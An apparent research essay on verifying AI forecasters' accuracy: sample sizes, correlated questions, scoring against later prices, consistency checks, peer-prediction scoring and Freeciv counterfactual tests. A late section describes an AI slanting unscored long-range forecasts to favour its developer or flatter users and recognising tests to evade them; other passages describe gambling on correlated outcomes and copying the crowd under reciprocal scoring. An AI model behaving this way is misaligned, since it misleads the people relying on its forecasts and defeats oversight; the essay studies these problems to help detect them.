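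Some older evidence suggests that better methods soon stop adding much accuracy. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets on American football with a model that knew only which team was at home and how many of its last 16 games each team had won. The market's typical error in predicting the final points difference was 13.3 points, and the model's was 13.7, or 3% worse. For the opening-weekend revenue of films, a model based on the number of screens and web searches was 6% worse than the market.

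The study's figures for discrimination imply that the market's Brier score was better than the simple model's by about 0.009 in football and 0.003 in baseball.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the wider lesson. He points out that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. Goel and colleagues had considered this objection and found that the market's lead was still small when a winning team played a losing one. But Alexander also notes that sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 in Brier score, while Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. World events are evidently more predictable than football, though we can't tell from these scores how much the Pros could still improve.

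Alexander then makes three guesses about the best possible AI forecaster, using a scale on which the Pros score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100:

- If the AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56.
- If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65.
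- If its lead is comparable to that of chess programs over human champions, it would score 85.

Alexander illustrates these scores with a hypothetical market that very good human forecasters price at 50%. For events that go on to happen, the three AIs would forecast 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Alexander calls the calculations "napkin math" and relied partly on AI for them. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

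These averages understate the AI's advantage. Suppose a calibrated AI forecast either 54% or 46% on every such question. Its average forecast on events that happened would be only 50.3%, because many of the events it put at 46% would also happen. To average 54%, it would have to forecast about 64% or 36%, which would give it a score edge of about 0.02 over the price. To average 62%, it would have to forecast about 75% or 25%, for an edge of about 0.06. The edge would be smaller on markets where the price is near 0% or 100%.

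### How many questions does a given edge require?

Luck makes the score edge vary from question to question, and a test needs enough questions for this variation to average out. A common standard is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test. This means that if the AI has no edge, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, and if the AI has an edge of the assumed size, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of independent questions required is roughly:

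(2.8 × standard deviation ÷ edge)²

The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench provide a realistic standard deviation. Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for their edge over the market on 57 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question.

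| True score edge | Independent questions required |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 330 |
| 0.005 | 1,300 |
| 0.003 | 3,700 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. An edge as large as the superforecasters' measured 0.0173 would take about 110 questions to detect, so a test with 57 had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

These figures are only a guide, because the standard deviation depends on how far the forecasts are from the price. An AI that stays close to the price has less variable results, but it also has less room to beat it.

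A trader can estimate the number of bets needed in the same way. Suppose an AI buys contracts at 50 cents on events with a true chance of 54%. It makes 4 cents per contract on average, but each contract gains or loses 50 cents, so the AI needs about 1,200 bets to show that its profit is not luck. A fee of 1.75 cents per contract would raise this to about 3,900.

Showing that the AI's forecasts are more accurate than the price takes about four times as many questions as showing that its bets make money. If the price is 50%, the bets make money when the events happen more than 50% of the time, but a forecast of 54% has a better Brier score than the price only when they happen more than 52% of the time. The true chance of 54% is 4 percentage points above the first threshold and 2 above the second. The table assumes that the AI knows the true chances and pays no fees.

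| True chance of events priced at 50 cents | Bets required to show a profit | Questions required to show greater accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1,200 | 4,900 |
| 62% | 130 | 510 |
| 64% | 90 | 370 |
| 75% | 25 | 95 |

The last two rows correspond to the low and high ends of Alexander's estimates. If Alexander is right, a few hundred closely contested questions could show that an AI was near the limit of what is possible.

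The edges measured so far are harder to confirm. In the trading simulation by Gu and colleagues, the edges of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the better version of Gemini 3.1 Pro were only just significant. Judging by the widths of their intervals, a test would need roughly 1,500 to 1,700 events to have an 80% chance of detecting edges of that size, but the simulation had between 866 and 1,140 events for each model. A second study of the same size could easily miss these edges even if they are real. The measured edges are also likely to be overestimates, because a small edge usually reaches significance in a test this size only when chance inflates the estimate.

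A test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction needs a similar number of questions. Testers would first have to choose the smallest lead that counts as meaningful, such as 0.01. If the AI and the humans were equally good, a test with about 330 questions would have an 80% chance of ruling out a lead that large. A smaller test that found no significant difference would not support the prediction.

### Why linked questions count for less

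The calculations above assume that results on different questions are independent, but real questions are often linked. If an AI is too confident that one party will win an election, it may also misjudge questions about the next finance minister, the budget and the exchange rate.

If questions come in groups of k, and the score edges within a group have a correlation of r, a test needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so a test for an edge of 0.01 needs about 920 questions instead of 330. Correlated outcomes increase the number only if they make the edges correlated. If the AI and the market gave the same forecasts on every question connected to an election, a surprising result would affect both scores equally and leave the edges unchanged.

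Gu and colleagues dealt with the simplest kind of link, between forecasts on the same event, by treating those forecasts as a single group when they calculated their intervals. Their 94,453 forecasts therefore amount to only about a thousand independent results for each leading model. This method does not account for links between different events. Paleka and colleagues note that something like the Covid-19 pandemic affects almost every question about the period.

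### How one bold guess can win a season

A forecaster can also win by gambling when questions are linked. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI asked in September 2024 to forecast political and economic events in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for both possibilities, while a gambler assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. If that candidate wins, the gambler gets a better score than the honest forecaster.

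In the paper's simple model of this, a hidden coin toss decides whether all questions in a test have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of resolving Yes. The honest forecast is 50% for each question, while the gambler always says two thirds.

| Forecaster | Average log score if the guess is right | Average log score if the guess is wrong | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
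| Gambler (67%) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |

The gambler is worse on average but has an even chance of winning. Adding questions doesn't help, because they all depend on the same coin toss. If the gambler guesses the toss correctly, a standard test on 260 questions has an 80% chance of declaring the gambler significantly better.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who used such tactics, deliberately arranging the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They doubt that current AI models do this on purpose, because the models' forecasts are too inconsistent. But if many models have different biases, the one whose bias happens to match that year's outcomes will tend to come first.

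The remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each. Otherwise, the same election could decide the results of two periods. The number of periods matters as well as the number of questions, because a forecaster is less likely to win every period by luck when there are more of them. For example, someone who guesses one coin toss per period has about a 3% chance of being right five times in a row.

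Rankings in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions per season, can change a lot from one season to the next. Astral Codex Ten found that only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer season. Preseen's AI had fallen from third to 40th.

### What happens when there are many entrants

When researchers test many forecasters, some will do well by luck. If 100 forecasters with no edge over the market each answered a different set of 57 questions, the best of them would typically appear to have an edge of about 0.022, given the standard deviation above. That is larger than the superforecasters' measured edge.

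The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 527 entries that Dominus tested, a p-value would have to be below 0.000095. Redrawing the questions 2,000 times cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005, so Dominus could not apply this correction and used a less strict one. At the Bonferroni threshold, detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 950 questions, nearly three times as many as for a single forecaster.

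Running the contest in two stages takes less work. Researchers can use the first set of questions to choose the most promising system, then test only that system on new questions. The second test again needs about 330 questions to detect an edge of 0.01. The system must stay the same between the two stages, and its developers must not be able to enter several versions and pick the winner afterwards.

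### Why the human forecasts take longest

Gathering enough AI forecasts is fairly easy. ForecastBench has 250 market questions in every two-week round, and by August 2026 some AI systems had forecasts on about 3,000 resolved market questions. Half of the market questions have prices within 5 cents of $0 or $1, so they provide less evidence than the rest, but an AI could still collect several hundred useful results within a year or two.

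People answer far fewer questions. The superforecasters' round in July 2024 had 90 market questions, and only 57 of them had resolved two years later. Metaculus gives its Pros about 100 questions per season. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, one season is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points between the Pros and the bots. Detecting a 2-point gap would take more than six seasons, and a 1-point gap would take about 26.

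In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea within a year of whether AI would level off near top humans or go far beyond them, and a decisive answer within two. At three seasons a year, the Metaculus contest would have about 600 questions in two years, enough to detect a steady lead of about 2 points. Two years should therefore be enough to notice if AI pulls far ahead on questions that resolve within a few months, but would not be enough to tell a very small lead from none or to learn much about questions that take ten years to resolve.

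### Why quick results can mislead

ForecastBench makes new models wait 50 days before they appear on its leaderboard. According to Dominus, the organisers found that by then the correlation between rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, though about 30% of the systems in the top quarter later drop out of it. This is good enough for a rough ranking. But even a stable ranking can be wrong about questions that resolve slowly, because it mostly reflects those that resolve quickly.

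The questions that resolve first are also a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether events will happen within five years, and each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over that time. After one year, about 40 questions will have resolved Yes, and none will have resolved No, because the other events still have four years in which to happen.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score after one year | Brier score after five years |
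|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 40% (too high) | 0.36 | 0.20 |

After one year, the worse forecaster seems far better. An AI that exaggerates the chance of dramatic change could therefore lead a contest for years before the questions where no such change happened are counted. As with backtests, researchers should count a question only once its deadline has passed.

Waiting is also a problem because developers replace AI models faster than long questions resolve. Questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, which tested models such as GPT-4o, are still resolving, but the results are of little use to someone choosing a model in late 2026. A company could instead build a record for its forecasting method while upgrading the underlying model, but that record would combine results from different systems.

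Backtests avoid the wait, but the period they can cover is getting shorter. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers now release models sooner after their training data ends, and also replace them sooner. Researchers therefore have fewer questions whose answers a current model hasn't seen, and those questions have shorter horizons.

### What is known about long-range forecasts

There is little evidence, even for people, on whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones, though it would help if they were. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* concludes that we can't know how quickly superforecasters' accuracy would have declined if the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified them, had used much longer horizons. It adds that the results are compatible with a fairly slow decline.

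*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest test. It covers forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years that people made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a follow-up article, Tetlock calls the specialists' success a surprise, because earlier research had suggested that they struggle to beat well-informed generalists. The study covered variables that rarely change, which gave forecasters a better chance than most 25-year questions would.

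A single overall score can be a misleading measure of an AI's long-range forecasts, because the AI might beat humans on nuclear proliferation and lose to them on borders. Finding out whether it does could take 25 years.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, who answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Three years later, only 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38, with no significant difference.

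Groups with similar accuracy overall can differ widely on one subject, as superforecasters and experts did on AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

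Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast beat individuals but not the trend rule. A test of AI on slow-moving questions should include both rules, since an AI could beat individual humans just by extending trends.

In the tournament, people's short-range accuracy also had no clear relationship to how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100, so we can't choose between the competing long-range views by asking which one the most accurate short-range forecasters hold. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. If two AI systems disagreed about the same risks, their short-range scores might not help us choose between them either.

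Debate did not settle the matter either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed its views much. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

Some long-range questions never get a clear answer. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, notes, for example, that a government agency may stop publishing the figures a forecast depends on. Researchers who start a 20-year test should therefore name a substitute source in advance.

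### Can a later market price replace the outcome?

Researchers can score a forecast against a later market price instead of the outcome. Sports bettors often judge their bets this way. If they bet on a team at odds that imply a 50% chance, and the odds imply 54% just before the game starts, they take this as a sign of a good bet, whether or not the team wins.

Suppose an AI forecasts 60% when the market price is 50 cents, and a week later the price is 58 cents. Measured against the later price, the AI's squared error is 0.0004 and the original price's is 0.0064, so the AI's error is lower by 0.006.

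Gu and colleagues show that their profit formula still holds if the next market price replaces the event's true probability. In their "momentum strategy", the trader holds the matching bet and adjusts it whenever the forecast or the price changes. The trader then only needs to predict the next price movement. Their 26-day live pilot used this strategy.

The main advantage is that prices vary much less than outcomes. Market prices on ForecastBench improved by about 0.008 in Brier score over ten days. If the newer prices were fair, this implies that prices typically moved by about 9 cents, whereas a contract bought at 50 cents gains or loses 50 cents when it resolves.

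In the earlier example, events have a true chance of 54% and a price of 50 cents. If price changes have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the number of bets needed depends on how much of the 4-cent error the market corrects before the later price is recorded.

| Share of the error that the market corrects | Average price rise | Bets required |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 cents | 50 |
| Half | 2 cents | 200 |
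| A fifth | 0.8 cents | 1,200 |
| None | 0 | The test can't detect the edge |

If the market corrects all of its error, 50 bets scored against the later price are as informative as 1,200 scored against the outcome. If it corrects only a fifth of its error, the later price is no more informative per bet than the outcome, though it is still available sooner.

The method relies on the later price being fair, meaning that events priced at 58 cents, for example, happen 58% of the time whatever the AI said earlier. On average, measuring the AI's edge against the later price then gives the same result as measuring it against the outcome. But suppose the true chance is 60%, the AI says 60%, and traders keep the price at 50 cents until the event happens. The AI's real edge is 0.01, but measured against the later price it is −0.01, because the price never came to reflect the AI's better estimate.

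Judging an AI by later price changes can also overstate its skill. The AI could predict how traders' beliefs will change, for example that they will overreact to a news story, without knowing any more about the event. Its forecasts could even cause the price change if other traders copy them or use similar models, and in a thin market the AI's own orders might be enough to move the price. A stray offer at an odd price can also mislead, because the next recorded price will probably be closer to normal, and any forecaster who ignored the offer will seem to have predicted the change.

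The original version of ForecastBench scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the crowd's current forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score under this kind of scoring by copying the crowd's forecast. Scoring against a later price avoids this only if the AI has to commit to its forecast before that price is available.

Later prices can still give an early warning. In the price-hidden test described earlier, the returns on settled contracts were too uncertain to judge the models by, but price movements within two days were already evidence against them.

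Developers can discard weak systems within weeks by checking whether market prices move towards the systems' forecasts. To show that an AI is better than the market, they should also check whether its forecasts prove more accurate than the market's when the questions resolve. This matters most for questions about the distant future. A market on an event in 2040 may move towards an AI's forecast next month, but that only shows that traders have changed their minds.

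## Could humans still verify an edge greater than their own?

Humans can verify that an AI forecasts better than they do as long as they can later see what happened, because checking whether an event took place doesn't require forecasting skill or an understanding of the AI's reasoning. But people would also like such an AI to tell them what a new law would do or how likely a catastrophe is, and events may never show whether those answers were right. Other evidence can help there, but it is much weaker than a record of outcomes.

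### How outcomes verify a better forecaster

People had trouble judging experts long before AI. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war and what would come next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). An outsider could hardly have settled the disagreement by judging their arguments, but anyone can compare dated predictions with later events.

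The same method works for an AI that is better than any human. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to many events that the market prices at 60 cents. If about 80% of them happen, the AI was closer to the truth than the market, even if nobody understands its reasons.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compare judging a superhuman forecaster with judging a chess program. People can easily see that a program wins its games, but they can't reliably judge its individual moves. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, yet it sometimes evaluates a position very differently after the board is rotated or reflected, which should make no difference. In 0.6% of 200,000 test positions, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Similarly, a superhuman record shows that an AI's forecasts are better on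 average, but any single forecast could still be badly wrong.

Humans also have to establish correctly what happened. An expert checked 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated and resolved automatically, and found three that needed to be annulled. The system had annulled only one of them.

Wrong resolutions hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose the market gives each of a set of events a 90% chance, the AI gives each 99%, and 99% of them happen. The AI's expected Brier score is then 0.008 better than the market's. But if the testers resolve 5% of the questions incorrectly, only 94.1% of the events will appear to have happened. That is closer to 90% than to 99%, so the AI's expected score becomes 0.0007 worse than the market's. People will therefore need to resolve questions more carefully as AI forecasts improve.

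### What can outcomes not show?

Some forecasts have no outcome to score, or one that says very little about the forecast.

| Type of forecast | Example | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Distant event | Sea levels will rise by a metre by 2100 | The outcome, until long after people have to act |
| Conditional forecast whose condition never happens | If the Democrats win, the stock market will probably crash (and they lose) | What would have followed a Democratic win |
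| Causal claim | A tax cut would raise employment | Employment in the same country and year under the other policy |
| Rare disaster | There is a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | How often such disasters happen, because there are too few cases |
| Forecast that changes what people do | A bank will probably fail | Whether the bank would have failed if nobody had heard the forecast |

Conditional forecasts can also give a misleading record when people act on them. Suppose a charity funds only the projects to which an AI gives a good chance of success. It will never find out whether the rejected projects would have succeeded, so the AI could be far too pessimistic about unusual projects and still have an excellent record. The charity could check for this bias by funding a few rejected projects at random.

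Causal claims are even harder to verify, because a correct conditional forecast can still suggest the wrong cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages if the law passed, and 8% if it did not. It put the chance of such a law at only 1.5%, and reasoned that it would probably pass only after some terrible shock, which would also explain the damages. The difference between the two forecasts therefore does not show that a pause would make a disaster about eight times as likely.

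Here are invented numbers that give almost the same forecasts, even though the pause makes a disaster less likely in both situations.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a pause | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance of disaster without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.5% | 5% | 7% |

About two thirds of pauses follow a shock, so the chance of disaster is 62% given a pause and 8% given no pause. Finding the effect of the pause itself requires giving shock and no shock the same weights, 2% and 98%, with or without a pause. The pause then lowers the chance of disaster from 8.8% to 6.7%.

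This correction works only if the forecaster includes everything that influences both the pause and the damages. Alexander points out that an AI could account for ten yes-or-no factors by forecasting all 1,024 combinations, which would be far too much work for a person. But people could not tell from the outcome whether the AI had left out an important factor.

FutureSearch more simply tells its AI to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast the result of each option. It recommends this only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The company believes the method works as well as a great human forecaster, but bases this on reasoning it has observed rather than on scored forecasts.

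Observers can see whether a rare disaster happens, but the outcome barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose one AI puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. An observer who initially trusts them equally, and then sees no catastrophe, should give the first a 50.7% chance of being right. Whichever forecast is right, there is at least a 97% chance that no catastrophe will happen and the observer will learn almost nothing.

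Forecasts that change what people do can be accurate and still cause harm. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. If depositors stay calm when the AI announces 2% and panic when it announces 90%, both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so a good score can't show that the AI chose the harmless one. Testers could seal some forecasts until the outcome is known, but then nobody could use them to prevent a failure.

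### Does accuracy carry over to unchecked questions?

People often infer that an AI with a good record on resolved questions will also do well on questions that nobody can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chances of catastrophes. The institute suggests that these forecasts could be an important input to debates about risk, partly because the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy. The project's main page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), says the models also give conditional forecasts, such as how the risks would change if AI advanced faster than expected.

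This inference is reasonable if both sets of questions require the same skills. Finding good sources and looking up how often similar events have happened should help with almost any forecast. But a forecaster with a good record may still have a weakness that affects only the unchecked questions.

Conditional questions are one example. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump to the level of ordinary forecasts. They would not guess whether current systems were better or worse than the average smart human at conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

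Forecasts of AI progress may be another. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem, described earlier, came only months before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That one result is modest evidence against the forecasters, since 5% events should happen one time in 20. But Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is much harder to explain by bad luck. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

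An overall score can hide such a weakness. If 3% of a test's questions are about AI, and a forecaster's Brier score on those is worse by 0.20, its overall score is worse by only 0.006.

The format of the questions can also hide a forecaster's weakness. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 models forecast a range of possible values for quantities that grow ever faster and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic. More capable models did worse on long-range forecasts, mainly because they extrapolated the growth too far when setting the top of their range. The pattern appeared in a simulated game and in real data on measles, Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. On yes-or-no questions about the game, however, more capable models had better Brier scores.

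When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high. The failure did not appear with influenza data, and telling the models that they were looking at Covid-19 cases reversed the pattern. But a test of yes-or-no questions would miss this failure, which affects the kind of event that people worry about most.

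### Replaying history in Freeciv

In a computer game, researchers can observe what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe the method:

1. Computer players play to turn 60, and the researchers save the game.
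2. The AI forecaster reads a report on the state of the world and answers questions about later turns, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. They might give a civilization 500 gold or switch its government to a republic.
4. The AI forecasts again, knowing about the change.
5. The game continues from the copy, and the researchers score the new forecasts against what happens.

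The researchers altered only one thing, so nothing like the shock in the pause example can have caused both that change and its apparent effects. They can also replay the same position many times with different random events. If a city falls in 30 of 100 replays, its true chance of falling was about 30%. Nobody can measure that chance for a real city.

In early trials, all nine selected models made better forecasts when they knew about the change than when they didn't, by 0.013 to 0.062. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 after the switch to a republic, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

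Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and 11 newer models. They scored the predicted size of each effect on a scale where a perfect prediction gets 1 and predicting no effect gets 0. In the main setting, all 11 models scored below 0, from −0.65 to −0.08. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect, as for real ones.

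Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably indicate skill at predicting the effects of changes or giving useful advice. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities such as treasury size, but Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting the effects of changes. Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its advice to an AI player was less useful.

Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its computer players follow programmed rules. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might still be similar in the game and the real world. Models' overall scores in Li and colleagues' study correlate with real forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, but each comparison involved only four to six models. Randomised trials would be a useful complement, because an AI can forecast the effect of a drug or a job-training scheme before anyone knows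 the result. Neither method can test a claim about the effect of a unique event, such as a treaty between two countries.

Freeciv also has no good human benchmark yet. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten people answered 24 questions. Their combined forecasts were no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, so beating them would prove very little about an AI's forecasting skill.

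### Checking forecasts against each other

Fluri and colleagues suggest another way for humans to find errors in a system that is better than they are. Even if nobody can tell whether a forecast is right, it may clearly contradict the system's other forecasts. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

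"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions about the years up to 2050. In 11% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. It also predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of such errors by the profit a trader could make from them without any risk. Suppose an AI gives these three forecasts:

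- The Democrats have a 50% chance of winning the next election.
- If they win, there is a 60% chance that unemployment will rise.
- There is a 40% chance that they will win and unemployment will rise.

The first two forecasts imply that the third should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the AI will buy and sell $1 contracts at its own probabilities, a trader can make a guaranteed 10 cents. The second contract in the table refunds its price if the Democrats lose.

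| Trade | Democrats win, unemployment rises | Democrats win, unemployment does not rise | Democrats lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one contract on both events at 40 cents | −$0.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Buy one contract on rising unemployment if they win, at 60 cents | $0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Buy 0.6 contracts on a Democratic win at 50 cents | $0.30 | $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| **Total** | **$0.10** | **$0.10** | **$0.10** |

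The trader doesn't need an opinion about the election or the economy. The profit proves that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to several language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. The check in the example was among the most informative. On questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between how much a model violated that check and its Brier score was 0.92. Other checks were much less useful. For the check that compares an event with its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the link.

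Consistency checks give immediate results even for distant questions, so Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks on events up to 2028. But passing the checks does not prove that forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of them, including the check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Someone who works out every probability correctly from a false theory of politics would pass them all.

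Newer models can be much more consistent than they are accurate. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that most of their models already did very well on two simple consistency checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) set harder problems, such as judging a claim from reports by sources who may be careful or careless. The models gave an overall probability and, separately, the probabilities needed to calculate it. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall probability differed from the calculated one by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Its average error was much larger, equivalent to about 8 points for a probability near 50%.

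Still, for every model Potash tested, the most inconsistent answers had at least twice the average error of the most consistent ones. A person who can't judge an AI's forecasts could therefore use inconsistency to decide which ones to treat with caution.

Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them much better. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1.

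| Method | Reduction in violations where probabilities should add up to 100% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | 100% | 2.8% better |
| Ask a language model to make them consistent | 100% | 4.0% worse |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | 86% | 9.3% better |

The most accurate method left some inconsistencies unresolved. When it had no access to the reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from reconsidering the evidence.

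Consistency also becomes a weaker sign of accuracy if developers train for it directly, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers to satisfy particular consistency checks. It improved on those checks, but not reliably on others or in accuracy.

### Rewarding agreement

Another way to score forecasts without outcomes is to compare them with other people's. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, two groups forecast the same question separately, and each tries to predict the other's answer. If both expect the other to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the most defensible probability.

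*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment on questions with known outcomes. It reports that people under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people without such incentives, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored on the real outcome. The survey notes that the experiment's design differed somewhat from true reciprocal scoring.

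Reciprocal scoring is a type of peer prediction, which scores people's answers by how well they match or predict the answers of others. Some peer prediction methods reward a match on an unusual answer more than a match on a common one, so that people do not all give the obvious answer.

These methods can encourage effort and honesty, but they can't confirm that an AI is better than the people it is compared with. Suppose an AI gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and the other forecasters gave 5%. If reciprocal scoring uses the squared distance from the others' forecast, so that lower scores are better, the results are as follows.

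| AI's forecast | Reciprocal score | Brier score once the event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 |

Reciprocal scoring gives the best score to a forecaster who matches the crowd exactly. The more an AI improves on the crowd, the worse it scores, so it has an incentive to report the crowd's forecast instead of its own. Using a second group of AIs as the reference would help only if they had the same insight, and they might agree with the first AI because they share its mistakes.

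### Forecasters that answer differently when nobody is scoring

A good record is also weak evidence about unscored questions if the AI answers those differently. An AI might forecast next month's elections as well as it can, but slant its answers about the distant future to favour its developer or please the user. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because if developers train an AI only on questions that resolve quickly, they may never correct its biases on the rest.

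Testers can make this harder by randomly choosing which forecasts to check after the AI has answered. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 forecasts about private companies, and finding out what happened to each one is expensive, so the testers investigate a random 200. The AI can't predict which ones they will pick, so it can't safely be careless with any of the 1,000.

If only a fifth of the forecasts are checked and the scores affect the AI's training, the testers should give each checked forecast five times the usual weight. Overstating a probability by 20 percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04. Without the extra weight, the average penalty across all forecasts would be only 0.008. The extra weight brings it back to 0.04.

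For events with a true chance near 50%, checking 200 forecasts gives testers about an 80% chance of detecting that an AI overstates its probabilities by 10 points on average. Those checks would probably miss a more selective bias. If the AI overstated a random tenth of its forecasts by 20 points, the average bias would be 2 points, and testers would need about 4,900 checks to detect it. Testers who suspect bias on a particular topic, such as the developer's own products, can improve their chance of finding it by checking more forecasts on that topic.

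Humans can also compare copies of the same AI, telling one that they will score its answer and another that they will not. If the answers differ systematically, the AI is responding to the prospect of a score. The test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works even for questions about 2100, but an AI that recognised the test could answer the same way in both cases.

Random checks don't help with questions that nobody can ever score. If an AI can recognise these questions, it has no scoring incentive to answer them honestly. When the questions are about decisions, people can make some of them scorable by occasionally choosing an option at random, as in the charity example, but they can hardly do this with wars or constitutional reforms.

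### When to act on a forecast that seems wrong

In July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty that would slow down AI and include cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently committed its money and energy to such a treaty.

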